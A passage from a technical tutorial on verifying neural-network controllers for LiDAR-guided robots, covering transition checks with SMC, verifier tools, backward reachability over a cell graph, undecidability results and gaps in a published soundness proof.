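and the pair in the LiDAR image becomes (8 − x, (8 − x) tan φ). The second number multiplies a function of position by a trigonometric function of the heading, so it is not affine in x and φ together. Keeping the position fixed doesn't help. For a robot 4 metres from a long wall, the distance is 4 metres at φ = 0 and 8 metres at 60 degrees. An affine function would give 6 metres at 30 degrees, but the true distance is 4.62.

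The regions would also change with the heading. With the scanner facing east, a robot at (3, 1.5) is in region A and its forward beam hits the slanted side of the wedge. If the scanner turns 10 degrees to the north, the beam from the same position passes the tip of the wedge and hits the east wall. The line separating the two cases also turns by 10 degrees, so position alone no longer determines which edge the beam hits. Adding the heading as a third coordinate would give regions with curved borders, which linear inequalities cannot describe exactly.

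This is why the method needs a fixed heading. A quadrotor can keep one because it can fly in any direction without turning, but a car has to turn to change direction, and a scanner fixed to its body turns with it. The assumption therefore excludes cars like the one in *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020), where a neural network steers an autonomous racing car using raw LiDAR measurements.

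## Checking whether the network can move the robot between two cells

Once each region has an affine sensor formula, only the network is still hard to reason about. A transition check searches one cell for a state whose successor lies in another cell. If no such state exists, the method deletes the arrow from the first cell to the second.

### The query as a list of constraints

Sun and colleagues write the transition check as a list of constraints on unknown numbers. The unknowns are the state x, its successor x', the LiDAR image d, the command u and, for each neuron, an input t (the weighted sum plus the constant) and an output h. The last column of the table shows the constraints for the check from cell 7 to cell 4 in the eight-cell corridor.

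| Constraint | General form | Corridor, cell 7 to cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start cell | position in region k₁, other coordinates in their intervals | 6 ≤ p < 7 |
| Target cell | the same for x', with the target's region and intervals | 3 ≤ p' < 4 |
| Motion | x' = Ax + Bu | p' = p + u |
| Sensor | d = Pζ(x) + Q for each beam, with the start region's P and Q | d = 8 − p |
| Neuron inputs | weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs | t₁ = d, t₂ = 4 − d |
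| Command | weighted sum of the last layer's outputs | u = 0.5h₁ + 1.5h₂ − 2.5 |
| Each neuron | either h = t and t ≥ 0, or h = 0 and t < 0 | the same for neurons 1 and 2 |

The arrow belongs in the graph exactly when some choice of numbers satisfies every row at once.

All the rows except the last consist of linear equations and inequalities, which always describe a convex set (one that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points). Linear programming can find a point in such a set, or prove that the set is empty, in polynomial time. The last row rules this out because a neuron's possible pairs of input and output lie on a bent line, which isn't convex. For example, a neuron can have input −1 and output 0, or input 1 and output 1, but not the pair halfway between them, input 0 and output 0.5.

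Choosing a phase for the neuron keeps only one straight part of that line. If we choose a phase for every neuron, the whole query becomes a linear program. But a network with M neurons has 2ᴹ phase assignments, and we can delete the arrow only if the linear program has no solution for any of them.

### How hard the query is in the worst case

*Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) notes that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for it could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody has found a fast algorithm for any of them. All known methods can take exponential time in the worst case.

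One of these other problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for v variables satisfies c clauses, each with three alternatives. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test problems that encode 3-SAT formulas as networks with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs. A network of this size can represent true as 1 and false as 0, and use one neuron to check each clause. For example, the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" fails only if x₃ = 1 and the other two are 0, and in that case the neuron max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 instead of 0. Two more neurons per variable detect inputs that are neither true nor false by computing max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which for x between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends. A fast method for deciding which outputs such networks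 can produce would therefore solve 3-SAT just as fast.

The LiDAR robot is an easier case than the 3-SAT networks, which are hard because longer formulas need more independent inputs. The robot's network may have hundreds of inputs, but within a region they all depend on the two position coordinates. Each first-layer neuron therefore changes phase along a straight line across the region (or not at all), and M lines cut a plane into at most 1 + M + M(M − 1)/2 pieces. For 30 neurons that is at most 466 pieces, compared with about a billion phase assignments. The neurons of a second layer can cut each piece again. The number of pieces can therefore grow quickly with the number of layers, but for a fixed number of layers it grows only polynomially with their width.

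### Satisfiability modulo convex programming

Sun and colleagues search the phase assignments with satisfiability modulo convex programming (SMC), which combines two solvers. A SAT solver makes the true-or-false choices by looking for a phase assignment that satisfies a list of clauses, which is empty at the start. It has no model of the robot or the network's weights. A convex solver then fixes those phases and tests whether the remaining constraints have a solution.

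If the constraints have a solution, it contains an actual state that makes the move, and the arrow stays. Otherwise, the convex solver looks for an irreducible infeasible set, which is a group of constraints that contradict each other but would no longer do so if any one were removed. At least one of the phases in this group must be wrong, which gives the SAT solver a new clause. The two solvers repeat this until they find a solution or the SAT solver runs out of assignments.

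The check from cell 7 to cell 4 might go like this:

| Round | Proposed phases | Contradiction | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both inactive | p < 7 makes d greater than 1, but neuron 1 is inactive only if d < 0 | neuron 1 is active |
| 2 | neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | p ≥ 6 makes 4 − d at least 2, but neuron 2 is inactive only if 4 − d < 0 | neuron 2 is active |
| 3 | both active | p' = 2p − 4.5 is at least 7.5, but cell 4 ends at 4 | neuron 1 or neuron 2 is inactive |

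No assignment satisfies all three clauses, so the arrow from cell 7 to cell 4 is removed. If the target were cell 8, round 3 would instead produce a solution such as p = 6.1, from which the robot moves to 7.7.

Contradictions that involve few neurons are useful because each one rules out many assignments. The one in round 1 involves only neuron 1, so its clause also excludes the assignment with neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active, and the solver never has to test it. In a network with 30 neurons, a clause that fixes one neuron's phase removes half of the assignments, or more than 500 million, while a clause that mentions all 30 phases removes only one.

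### The mixed-integer alternative

Another common approach is to turn the whole query into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable b that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't, together with four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ t, h ≤ Kb, h ≤ t + K(1 − b)

The constraints force h = t when b = 1 and h = 0 when b = 0. K is a constant at least as large as the maximum possible value of |t|. This is called a big-M encoding because people usually write the constant as M.

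A mixed-integer solver typically starts by allowing b to be any fraction between 0 and 1, because this leaves an ordinary linear program. If that program has no solution, neither does the original query. A large K makes this test very weak. A neuron with input −1 should output 0, but with K = 1000 and b = 0.4995 the inequalities allow an output of 499.5. With K = 3 they allow at most 1. A large K also magnifies rounding errors. If the solver accepts b = 0.00001 as zero and K is 100,000, a neuron that should be inactive can output 1.

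Sun and colleagues give numerical instability as a reason to prefer SMC, which needs no such constant. They also cite earlier work in which SMC handled large numbers of true-or-false variables better than mixed-integer solvers did. But their own experiments don't include a mixed-integer solver, so they don't show which is faster on the robot problem. Computing tight limits on each neuron's input and using these instead of a single large K also removes much of this instability.

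### Pre-processing each region

The first two clauses in the corridor example follow from the start cell, the sensor and the network alone, so they hold for every check that starts in cell 7, whatever the target cell. Sun and colleagues therefore collect such clauses before running any transition checks. They drop the target cell and the motion from the list of constraints and run SMC on the rest until it has found every phase assignment that can occur in the region. Each contradiction it finds becomes an extra clause in later checks. One run per region is enough, however many velocity intervals there are, because the network doesn't receive the velocity.

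To find the next possible assignment, the solver has to exclude those it has already found. An implementation has to remove these exclusions from the list before later checks, which would otherwise ignore phases that really occur and delete real arrows. The formula for adding the contradictions, as printed in 2018, lacked a "not" and so required the impossible combinations. Sun and colleagues corrected it in 2019.

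Their experiments used a solver called SATEX on a 2.5 GHz Intel Core i7 processor with 16 GB of memory. In the first one, they kept the region fixed and varied the network. These are some of the results from 2018:

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Possible assignments | Contradictions found | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 11 | 60 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 102 | 68 | 364 | 43 |
| 1 | 702 | 1,722 | 6,521 | 8,813 |
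| 2 | 102 | 58 | 5,629 | 293 |
| 2 | 182 | 152 | 44,773 | 12,533 |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 72,051 | 12,620 |
| 4 | 42 | 5 | 1,328 | 90 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise the first row, where only 11 of 2³² assignments are possible. The neuron counts appear to include two output neurons, which have no phase, because they describe the 102-neuron networks as having one layer of 100 or two layers of 50. That would leave 30 neurons with phases and about a billion assignments. More importantly, position has only two coordinates, which geometrically limits 30 neurons in one layer to 466 assignments. Most of the reduction comes from this limit. Narrowing 466 assignments to 11 is still useful, but it is a much smaller reduction than 2³² to 11.

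Depth matters more than size in these results. The two networks with 102 neurons have a similar number of possible assignments, but the one with two layers produced about 15 times as many contradictions and took almost seven times as long. Sun and colleagues suggest that contradictions involving early layers are more powerful. This is plausible because a second-layer neuron's input depends on the phases of the first layer. A contradiction in the second layer therefore usually holds only for a particular combination of first-layer phases, so its clause is long and removes few assignments.

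A second experiment compared eight regions using a network with two layers of 40 neurons. The number of possible assignments ranged from 3 to 55 and the time from 54 to 216 seconds. Larger regions generally had more possible assignments, as expected if more of the lines where neurons change phase cross them.

These times look very long for a problem in the plane. One could instead treat the region as a polygon, cut it along the line where the first neuron changes phase, then cut the pieces along the second neuron's line, and so on. After the first layer, each piece has its own affine formula for the next layer's inputs, so the cutting can continue in the same way. For the three-layer network with 45 possible assignments, this would take at most 60 × 45 = 2,700 attempts to cut a polygon with a line. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, whereas SMC took three and a half hours.

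### Single checks in 2018

Sun and colleagues then timed transition checks for 17 networks, with and without the clauses from pre-processing. Every run with the clauses finished, in 0.1 to 194 seconds, while 14 of the 17 runs without them hit a one-hour limit. For the three networks that finished without the clauses, adding them cut the time from 50 seconds to 0.5, from 16 to 0.1, and from 389 to 0.4.

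This comparison excludes pre-processing time. For the three-layer network with 62 neurons, the check took 59 seconds with the clauses, but finding such clauses for one region had taken 12,620 seconds. Pre-processing is therefore worthwhile mainly because one run serves all the checks that start in a region, of which there are a great many. The check times also vary erratically with network size. With two layers, the check took 11 seconds for 102 neurons, 0.8 seconds for 142 and 194 seconds for 182. Sun and colleagues don't report whether the arrow existed in each case, which could explain part of the variation, since a solver can stop as soon as it finds one state that makes the move.

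Once the possible assignments are known, the check doesn't need a SAT solver. Each assignment makes the network affine, so x' is an affine function of x, and one small linear program decides whether that function takes any state in the start cell to the target. In cell 7 of the corridor, only one assignment is possible, so each of the nine possible targets needs a single linear program. A region with 11 assignments needs at most 11 per check. The 152 assignments found for the network with 182 neurons would probably take about a second, while SMC's check took 194 seconds.

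### Approximate checks and timeouts

Extra arrows don't make the graph unsound, so a transition check can use a calculation that takes less compute but overestimates where the robot can go. If the overestimate doesn't touch the target cell, the robot can't make that transition, and deleting the arrow is sound.

The simplest such calculation tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number. From cell 7, the position is between 6 and 7, so the laser reading is between 1 and 2. The first neuron outputs between 1 and 2 and the second between 2 and 3, so the command is between 1 and 3 and the next position is between 7 and 10. The true range is 7.5 to 9.5, but the wider calculated range also excludes cells 1 to 7 and leaves the same two arrows.

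In cell 4 the same calculation gives a range of 2.5 to 4, but the true range is 3 to 3.5. The lower limit combines position 3 with a command that the network gives only near position 4. The low estimate adds an arrow from cell 4 to cell 3. Over the whole corridor the method gives 17 arrows instead of 13, but none of the extra arrows opens a path to a wall.

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error by bounding each neuron's output with two affine functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers. If a neuron keeps the same phase throughout the cell, both functions can be exact. If a cell instead ran from 3.5 to 4.5, neuron 2 would change phase in the middle. Its input t would range from −0.5 to 0.5, and its output would lie between 0 and the line 0.5(t + 0.5), which joins the outputs at the two ends. If these bounds are too loose to give an answer, the solver can split the cell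 at position 4, or equivalently consider the two phases separately, and calculate new bounds for each part. This is called branch and bound. With enough splitting it gives an exact answer, but the number of parts can grow exponentially.

Some verifiers therefore stop at a certain depth and return "unknown", as Marzari and colleagues explain. The arrow must stay after an "unknown" or a timeout, because the solver has neither found a state that makes the move nor proved that none exists. For example, deleting the arrow from cell 5 to cell 6 after a timeout would make cell 5 look safe, since its other arrows lead only to cell 4 and back to cell 5.

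Sun and colleagues use the merged regions from the primary lasers as another kind of overestimate. They first test a merged region as the target, and if the robot can't reach it, they delete the arrows to every cell in that region. From cell 7 of the corridor, a single check against the stretch from 0 to 7 would remove seven arrows. If the merged check doesn't rule out the move, they test the cells one by one.

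### Network verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Tools have changed a lot since 2018. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner and colleagues a year later both report that α,β-CROWN came first. It runs linear bound propagation on graphics processors, combines it with branch and bound, and adjusts the slopes of the bounding functions to make the bounds as tight as possible. For smaller networks, it can pass these bounds to a mixed-integer solver, which removes the need for a large K.

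Of the other entrants, NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, is the most similar to SMC. Its SAT solver proposes phases and learns a clause from each contradiction, but it tests the phases using approximate bounds on the network. NNV and nnenum push sets of inputs through the network layer by layer and can do so exactly for ReLU networks, much like cutting up the polygon but in any number of dimensions. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, combines several of these techniques. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

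The competition networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons and five inputs each, are now among the smaller ones. Early attempts to verify them took between seconds and days per query, and some never finished. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the competition, or about 94 per cent. We can't compare these results directly with the 2018 timings, because the hardware is different and Sun and colleagues' pre-processing lists all possible phase assignments, which is more work than answering one query.

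The sensor formula and the equation of motion are both affine, so they can be added to the network as extra layers. The combined network would map x to x', and these tools could then run the transition checks. Some of the competition problems already have this form. For example, cersyve combines a controller, the equations of motion and a safety certificate into a single network for systems with two to six state dimensions. The competition's new problem format also allows general linear constraints. A tool that accepts only boxes as input could use the smallest box around a region, together with that region's sensor formula. The extra positions in the box might add arrows but couldn't remove any.

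Even with 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 queries about image classifiers, including 14 per cent of the queries for one network. These classifiers have thousands of independent inputs, so the results are weak evidence about a network whose inputs all depend on two coordinates. Fewer tools can verify the closed loop as a whole. *ARCH26* (2026) reports on a competition for such systems in which four tools tackled 12 problems.

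A false report that there is no solution is worse for the robot than a slow answer, because it would delete a real arrow. This rules out some tools. SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs from samples, so its "no solution" answers aren't proofs, and NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for α,β-CROWN. They don't separate the two kinds of error, so it's unclear how many were false proofs. A long-term goal of the competition is to require tools to produce a proof whenever they report no solution.

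## Working backwards from collisions to a fixed point

After the last transition check, the method no longer needs the network or the sensor formulas, only the graph. Sun and colleagues find the cells that have a path to a collision by starting at the collisions and following the arrows backwards.

A single backward search gives an answer for every cell, whereas a forward search gives one only for the cell it starts from. A graph with 6,400 cells could therefore need 6,400 forward searches.

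### Cells that are unsafe from the start

The initial unsafe set, U(0), contains every cell with at least one state whose position is in an obstacle or on the workspace boundary. In the eight-cell corridor, cell 1 contains the wall at 0 and cell 8 contains the wall at 8. The outside state also belongs to U(0), but the published algorithm has no node for it, so an implementation has to add one. This gives U(0) = {1, 8, outside}.

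At this stage, a cell is unsafe if its region of the workspace touches a wall, whatever its velocity. For the drone with 64 velocity squares, one such region adds 64 cells to U(0), including those in which the drone is flying away from the wall. Finding these cells takes little computation, because it only requires testing whether each region meets an obstacle.

Sun and colleagues treat the robot as a point, but a real drone with a radius of 20 centimetres collides when its centre is still 20 centimetres from the wall. Counting every position within 20 centimetres of an obstacle as a collision accounts for this. The sensor formulas still use the true obstacles, so the modelled laser readings stay correct.

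### The iteration

A predecessor of a set of cells is a cell with at least one arrow into the set, and Pre(S) stands for all the predecessors of S. Each round adds the predecessors of the current unsafe set:

U(k) = U(k−1) ∪ Pre(U(k−1))

The iteration stops when a round adds nothing. In the corridor, this happens in round 3:

| Round | Predecessors of the unsafe set | New cells | Unsafe set after the round |
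|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1, 8, outside | 1, 8, outside |
| 1 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7 | 1, 6, 7, 8, outside |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, outside |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | none | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, outside |

Cells 2, 3 and 4 remain, so the method certifies the positions from 1 up to but not including 4. The robot is actually safe starting from any position with 0 < p ≤ 4.5. The method misses the first metre because cell 1 contains a wall, and it misses the stretch from 4 to 4.5 because cell 5 also contains positions above 4.5, from which the robot crashes. Splitting these cells would recover some of the missed positions.

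A robot that starts in a cell added to the unsafe set in round k cannot collide before step k, because U(k) contains exactly the cells with a path of at most k arrows to U(0), and every movement of the robot has a matching path. For example, cell 5 is added in round 2, so a robot that starts there cannot collide at step 0 or 1.

The true minimum for cell 5 is three steps, for example from 4.95 to 5.4, then 6.3, then 8.1. The graph gives a lower number because it contains the path 5 → 6 → 8, which no robot can follow. Robots from cell 5 enter cell 6 at positions below 5.5, but a robot must be at 5.75 or beyond to move from cell 6 to cell 8.

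Stopping early would give a finite-time guarantee. After k rounds, a robot that starts in any cell outside U(k) is safe through step k, but perhaps no longer. For example, cell 5 is still outside the unsafe set after round 1, but a robot that starts at 4.9 crashes at step 4. The guarantee has no time limit only if the iteration runs until the set stops growing.

### Running it as a graph search

A program that followed the formula literally would look at the whole unsafe set again in every round. A backward graph search gives the same result with less work:

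1. For each cell, list the cells that have an arrow to it.
2. Mark the cells in U(0) as unsafe and put them in a queue.
3. Take a cell from the queue and go through its list. Mark every unmarked cell on the list and add it to the queue.
4. Repeat step 3 until the queue is empty.

Each cell enters the queue at most once, so the program looks at each arrow at most once, and the running time is proportional to the number of cells plus the number of arrows. A graph with 6,400 cells has at most about 41 million arrows, which an ordinary computer can probably process in about a second. Nearly all the time goes into building the graph, since even the fastest single transition check took a tenth of a second in 2018.

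Sun and colleagues compute all the arrows first, but the search depends only on whether an unmarked cell has an arrow to a marked one. If the program ran each transition check only when the search needed the result, the corridor would need 26 checks instead of 72. It would never check for arrows from one safe cell to another, for instance.

The published algorithm also has a flaw. To save time, Sun and colleagues first test merged regions as targets, but they skip the merged region that contains the starting cell. Only a check can remove an arrow, so every arrow between two cells of the same merged region stays. As a result, one unsafe cell makes all the other cells in its merged region unsafe in the next round of the search.

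If we merged the corridor's cells in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on), cell 2 would keep a false arrow to cell 1 and become unsafe, so only cells 3 and 4 would remain safe. In the room with the wedge, all three merged regions touch a wall, so every cell would become unsafe, even with a grid of one-metre squares. The flaw can't make the method accept a dangerous cell, and running the skipped checks removes it. Only checks from a cell to itself are worth skipping, because such an arrow can't add a new cell to the unsafe set.

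### Why the iteration always stops

The unsafe set never shrinks and can gain only finitely many cells. Each round depends only on the set before it, so if one round adds nothing, no later round will. For a graph with N nodes, of which m are in U(0), at most N − m rounds can add cells, and one more is needed to confirm that the set has stopped growing.

Three of the corridor's nine nodes are in U(0), so the limit is six rounds, although two are enough here. If the robot moved exactly one metre towards the far wall at every step, the search would need all six rounds, adding cells 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 one at a time and leaving no safe cell.

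The final set is a fixed point, which means that applying the rule again leaves it unchanged. More precisely, it is a solution Z of the equation

Z = U(0) ∪ Pre(Z)

This equation can have several solutions. In the corridor, one is the set {1, 5, 6, 7, 8, outside} from the table. Adding cell 4 to that set gives another, adding cells 2 and 3 gives a third, and adding all three gives a fourth. Cell 4 can be added because it has an arrow to itself. If we label it unsafe, it has an arrow into an unsafe cell, so the label satisfies the equation even though no path from cell 4 leads to a wall.

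The iteration avoids such circular reasoning because it finds the smallest solution, or least fixed point. Every solution contains U(0), so it also contains the predecessors of U(0), their predecessors, and so on, which together are all the states that the iteration adds.

We can also find the safe cells directly by starting with all the cells outside U(0) and repeatedly removing those with an arrow that leaves the set. In the corridor, we start with cells 2 to 7, remove 6 and 7, and then remove 5. The result is a greatest fixed point, the largest set of cells that contains no cell of U(0) and that no arrow leaves.

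Sun and colleagues warn that their algorithm may not find the largest set of safe states. It does find the largest set of cells that can be proved safe from a given graph, so finding more safe states requires a better graph.

### Lifting the safe cells

Lifting turns the safe cells back into a set of states. Sun and colleagues define X_safe as the set of states x such that (x, s) is in Q for some safe cell s. For a drone, the result is a separate map of safe regions for each velocity square. An operator can check a planned start by looking up whether the cell for the drone's region and velocity square is safe.

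Each position in the corridor belongs to exactly one cell, so lifting is straightforward. In the workspace, a robot on the edge between a safe and an unsafe cell is in both, and its state counts as safe because the definition requires only one safe cell.

This is correct if Q is a simulation relation, because the robot's movement then has a matching path from the safe cell, and no path from a safe cell leads to a collision. The state is safe even if it also belongs to an unsafe cell, since that cell may be unsafe because of other states in it. A collision state can't be classified as safe, because every cell that contains it is in U(0).

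But a region's sensor formula can be wrong on its border, as D's is at (3, 2) in the room with the wedge. Suppose the cell on A's side of that border is unsafe and the one on D's side is safe. Under the definition, (3, 2) would then count as safe because of transition checks that gave the network a false sensor reading.

Assigning each border to the region with the correct formula avoids this. Calling a state safe only if every cell that contains it is safe also works, as long as at least one of those cells has the correct formula. This stricter rule excludes from the safe set only the edges between safe and unsafe cells, which have no area.

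### When the controller is still open

Engineers also use backward iteration to design controllers, but they define predecessors differently. During design they can still choose the command, so a cell is unsafe only if every available command could lead from it to an unsafe cell. A trained network's choice of command is already fixed, so a cell is unsafe if it has even one transition to an unsafe cell.

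The difference arises because the robot's exact position in cell 5 of the corridor determines which of the cell's three arrows it follows. A robot at 4.9, for example, can't take the arrow to cell 4, because its network moves it to 5.3. If we treated the arrows as choices, the arrow to cell 4 would make cell 5 look safe.

If a designer could choose any move of up to a metre in either direction, or no move, every position between the walls would be safe, because the robot could stay where it is. With the given network, only positions up to 4.5 are safe. A cell that the method rejects may therefore be unsafe because of the network rather than the robot's physics, and a better network might make it safe.

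### The same iteration without cells

We could also try to work backwards with exact sets of positions and so avoid the losses that cells cause. In the corridor, the robot has collided if it is at 0, at 8, or anywhere beyond the walls. Round 1 adds the positions from 6.25 to 8, and later rounds extend this unsafe stretch downwards through the same endless series of cuts that ruled out a finite bisimulation. After k rounds, it begins at

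4.5 + 3.5/2ᵏ

Each round halves the remaining distance to 4.5, so no round reaches it. After 20 rounds the distance is about 3 micrometres, and the set is still growing. Together, the infinitely many rounds give the right answer, that every position above 4.5 is unsafe. A person can see this from the formula, but a program that only computes one round after another never finishes.

Such a program can still detect any particular unsafe starting position. For example, it finds 4.9 in round 4. But it can never confirm that a robot starting at 4.5 is safe, because no matter how many rounds it has run, the next round might still reach 4.5.

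For the LiDAR robot, even a few exact rounds could take a lot of computation. The closed-loop system is piecewise affine, with one affine formula for each combination of a region and a possible phase assignment. With 100 regions and 11 assignments in each, the predecessors of a single convex target could consist of up to 1,100 separate pieces. After two rounds there could be 1.2 million.

### Why no exact method always works

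A better program might detect the pattern in the corridor and jump to the limit, but no program can do this for every piecewise-affine system. *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) showed that repeatedly applying a piecewise-linear map in two dimensions can carry out any computation. The state stores a computer program's memory, and each application of the map performs part of the computation. Deciding whether the state ever reaches a certain set can then amount to deciding whether the program ever finishes, which is the halting problem and cannot be solved in general by any algorithm.

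Reachability for piecewise-affine systems is therefore undecidable in two or more dimensions, as *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability for piecewise affine systems* (2016) notes. The result doesn't cover the corridor, which has only one dimension. Koiran and colleagues found that universal computation in one dimension requires more complicated maps.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves directly that reachability is undecidable for closed loops with a ReLU controller. The proof starts from the two-counter machine, a very simple computer whose memory consists of two whole numbers, called counters, and the number of the current program line. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or jumps to another line if the counter is zero. Even for such simple machines, the halting problem is undecidable.

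They build a network that performs one instruction per time step. To do this, the network has to detect which line q the program is on, and a few ReLUs are enough for such a test. For example,

max(0, q − ℓ + 1) − 2 max(0, q − ℓ) + max(0, q − ℓ − 1)

equals 1 if q is the line number ℓ and 0 if q is any other whole number. The physical part of the system does nothing except adopt the network's output as its new state. The system reaches the target exactly when the machine stops. The problem is undecidable even for a single starting state and a network with integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

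The problem remains undecidable even when the state space is bounded, as a robot's workspace is. The counters in this proof can grow without limit, but one can store a counter value n as 2⁻ⁿ, which always stays between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the counter halves this number, and subtracting 1 doubles it. This encoding requires unlimited precision, which the mathematical model has but a physical robot doesn't.

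None of these theorems is specifically about robots with LiDAR. But in an empty rectangular room, a westward and a southward beam give the robot's exact position, so if the robot can move far enough in one step, a suitable network can make its next position almost any continuous piecewise-affine function of the current one. Reachability is therefore probably no easier for such robots than for piecewise-affine maps in general.

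Some restricted versions of the problem are decidable. According to *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability for piecewise affine systems*, deciding whether a system can get from one region to another in a limited number of steps is NP-complete or co-NP-complete, depending on the version. Limiting the precision instead makes the problem PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Without such limits, Schilling and Zimmermann show that reachability is at least semi-decidable for a class of systems that includes linear motion. An algorithm can check one step, then two, and so on, and will eventually find a collision if one is possible. If none is possible, it runs forever, like the exact iteration in the corridor.

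Requirements other than collision avoidance have the same difficulty. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999) proved that no algorithm can decide for every continuous piecewise-affine system in three dimensions whether all its trajectories converge to the origin. This would matter for a robot that has to settle at a target position.

Undecidability means any method that always stops and never calls an unsafe state safe must fail to certify some safe states. The cell-based method is one of these, so no choice of cells could remove its conservatism for every robot. Undecidability applies to the whole class of systems, though, and doesn't make any particular robot hard to verify.

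Refining the cells indefinitely would not remove it either. Suppose every safe starting state eventually received a certificate once the cells were small enough. We could then run two programs side by side, one simulating the robot until it crashes and the other trying finer and finer cells until it finds a certificate. One of them would always finish, so together they would decide reachability, which is undecidable for piecewise-affine systems. Some of these systems must therefore have safe starting states that no finite division into straight-sided cells with rational coordinates can certify.

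## Why the safe set is sound, and the premises the proof needs

Failing to certify a safe state makes the method less useful, but certifying a dangerous one could cause a crash. To rule out the second error, Sun and colleagues state a theorem that every trajectory starting in X_safe is safe. The proof is short, but it depends on premises about the model, the solver and the robot, and some of these premises can fail in ordinary use.

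### The proof by induction

Suppose the robot starts in X_safe. By the definition of lifting, at least one safe cell contains its starting state. It remains to show that whenever a safe cell s contains the current state x, some safe cell contains the next state x'.

1. Q is a simulation relation, so s has an arrow to some cell s' that contains x'.
2. If s' were unsafe, s would be a predecessor of the unsafe set. The backward search stops only when the unsafe set includes all its own predecessors, so s would be unsafe as well. But s is safe, so s' must be safe too.

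Applying this to each step in turn shows that the robot is in a safe cell at every time step, however long it runs. U(0) includes every cell that contains a collision state, so no safe cell contains one, and the robot never collides. In the eight-cell corridor, for example, a robot that starts at 1.2 in cell 2 moves to 2.1 in cell 3, then to 2.55, 2.775 and so on, and never leaves cell 3.

Sun and colleagues give no separate proof of the theorem, which they say follows directly from the simulation relation. In their 2018 appendix, they derive the simulation relation from the correctness of the solver. The sensor formulas are affine and the regions are convex, so SMC can handle the constraints and therefore finds the right arrows. This argument does not address whether every successor has a cell.

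### The safe set is invariant

The induction also shows that X_safe is invariant, meaning that no trajectory leaves it. Conversely, any invariant set without collision states is a set of safe starting states, whatever method produced it.

This makes the safe set easier to check than to compute. A second engineer only has to confirm that no safe cell contains a collision state or has an arrow to an unsafe node. In the corridor, with three safe cells and six unsafe nodes (counting the outside state), this takes 18 of the 72 transition checks. The engineer doesn't need to trust the pre-processing, the merged regions or the backward search.

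The union of two invariant sets is also invariant, so an engineer can run the method twice with different cells and keep every state that either run certifies.

Invariance is also useful during operation. If separate instruments measure the robot's position and velocity, a monitor can check at every step whether the state is still in X_safe. If the robot leaves the set, it may still be safe, but at least one premise of the proof has failed.

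### Successors outside the modelled state space

Step 1 of the proof needs a cell that contains x'. Sun and colleagues define a transition system so that every successor is in X, but the equation x' = Ax + B f(d(x)) does not guarantee this. Their published algorithm has no state for the region outside X, so a move that leaves X produces no arrow.

To see what can go wrong, change the factor 1.5 in the corridor's controller to 3.5. The near half of the corridor behaves as before, but beyond p = 4 the robot now moves to p' = 4p − 12.5:

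| Cell | Positions | Next positions | Arrows to cells in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 to 5 | 3.5 to 7.5 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 6 | 5 to 6 | 7.5 to 11.5 | 8 |
| 7 | 6 to 7 | 11.5 to 15.5 | none |
| 8 | 7 to 8 | 15.5 to 19.5 | none |

Without an outside state, the search starts from cells 1 and 8, which contain the walls. It adds cells 5 and 6 in the first round and nothing in the second. Cell 7 has no arrows, so it isn't a predecessor of any cell and counts as safe, even though every robot that starts there goes through the far wall in one step.

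The problem doesn't appear with the original controller because some robots that start in cell 7 land in cell 8, which is enough to make cell 7 unsafe. More generally, the robot's next state changes continuously with its current state within a region, so the successors of a cell form a connected set. If that set lies partly inside the workspace and partly beyond it, some of it lies on the boundary, where every cell is already unsafe. Therefore, as long as velocities stay in range, the problem affects only cells from which every move ends beyond the boundary.

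Velocity has no such protection, because there is no wall at the edge of its range. Suppose the model covers speeds of up to 1 metre per second in each direction, and some drones in a cell accelerate to 1.2 while others stay below 1. The cell's arrows then account only for the slower drones. The graph omits the faster ones while they are still in the middle of the room, and they may hit a wall several steps later.

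This is a reading of the algorithm as published. One could instead treat the definition of a transition system as an assumption that the robot never leaves X. The theorem would then be correct, but only by assuming part of what the method is supposed to prove, that the robot never passes through the workspace boundary.

The definition of a safe trajectory has also changed. In 2018 it excluded only positions inside an obstacle or on the boundary, so a robot that jumped over the boundary satisfied it. In 2019 Sun and colleagues added that the position must stay in the workspace, but they did not add an outside state to the algorithm. Sun's 2022 thesis has the same definition and algorithm as in 2019.

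The unchecked arrows inside merged regions can hide the error. If cell 7 were merged with cell 8, it would keep a false arrow to cell 8, and the search would reject it because of that arrow. If cell 7 formed a merged region of its own, it would keep only an arrow to itself and would still count as safe.

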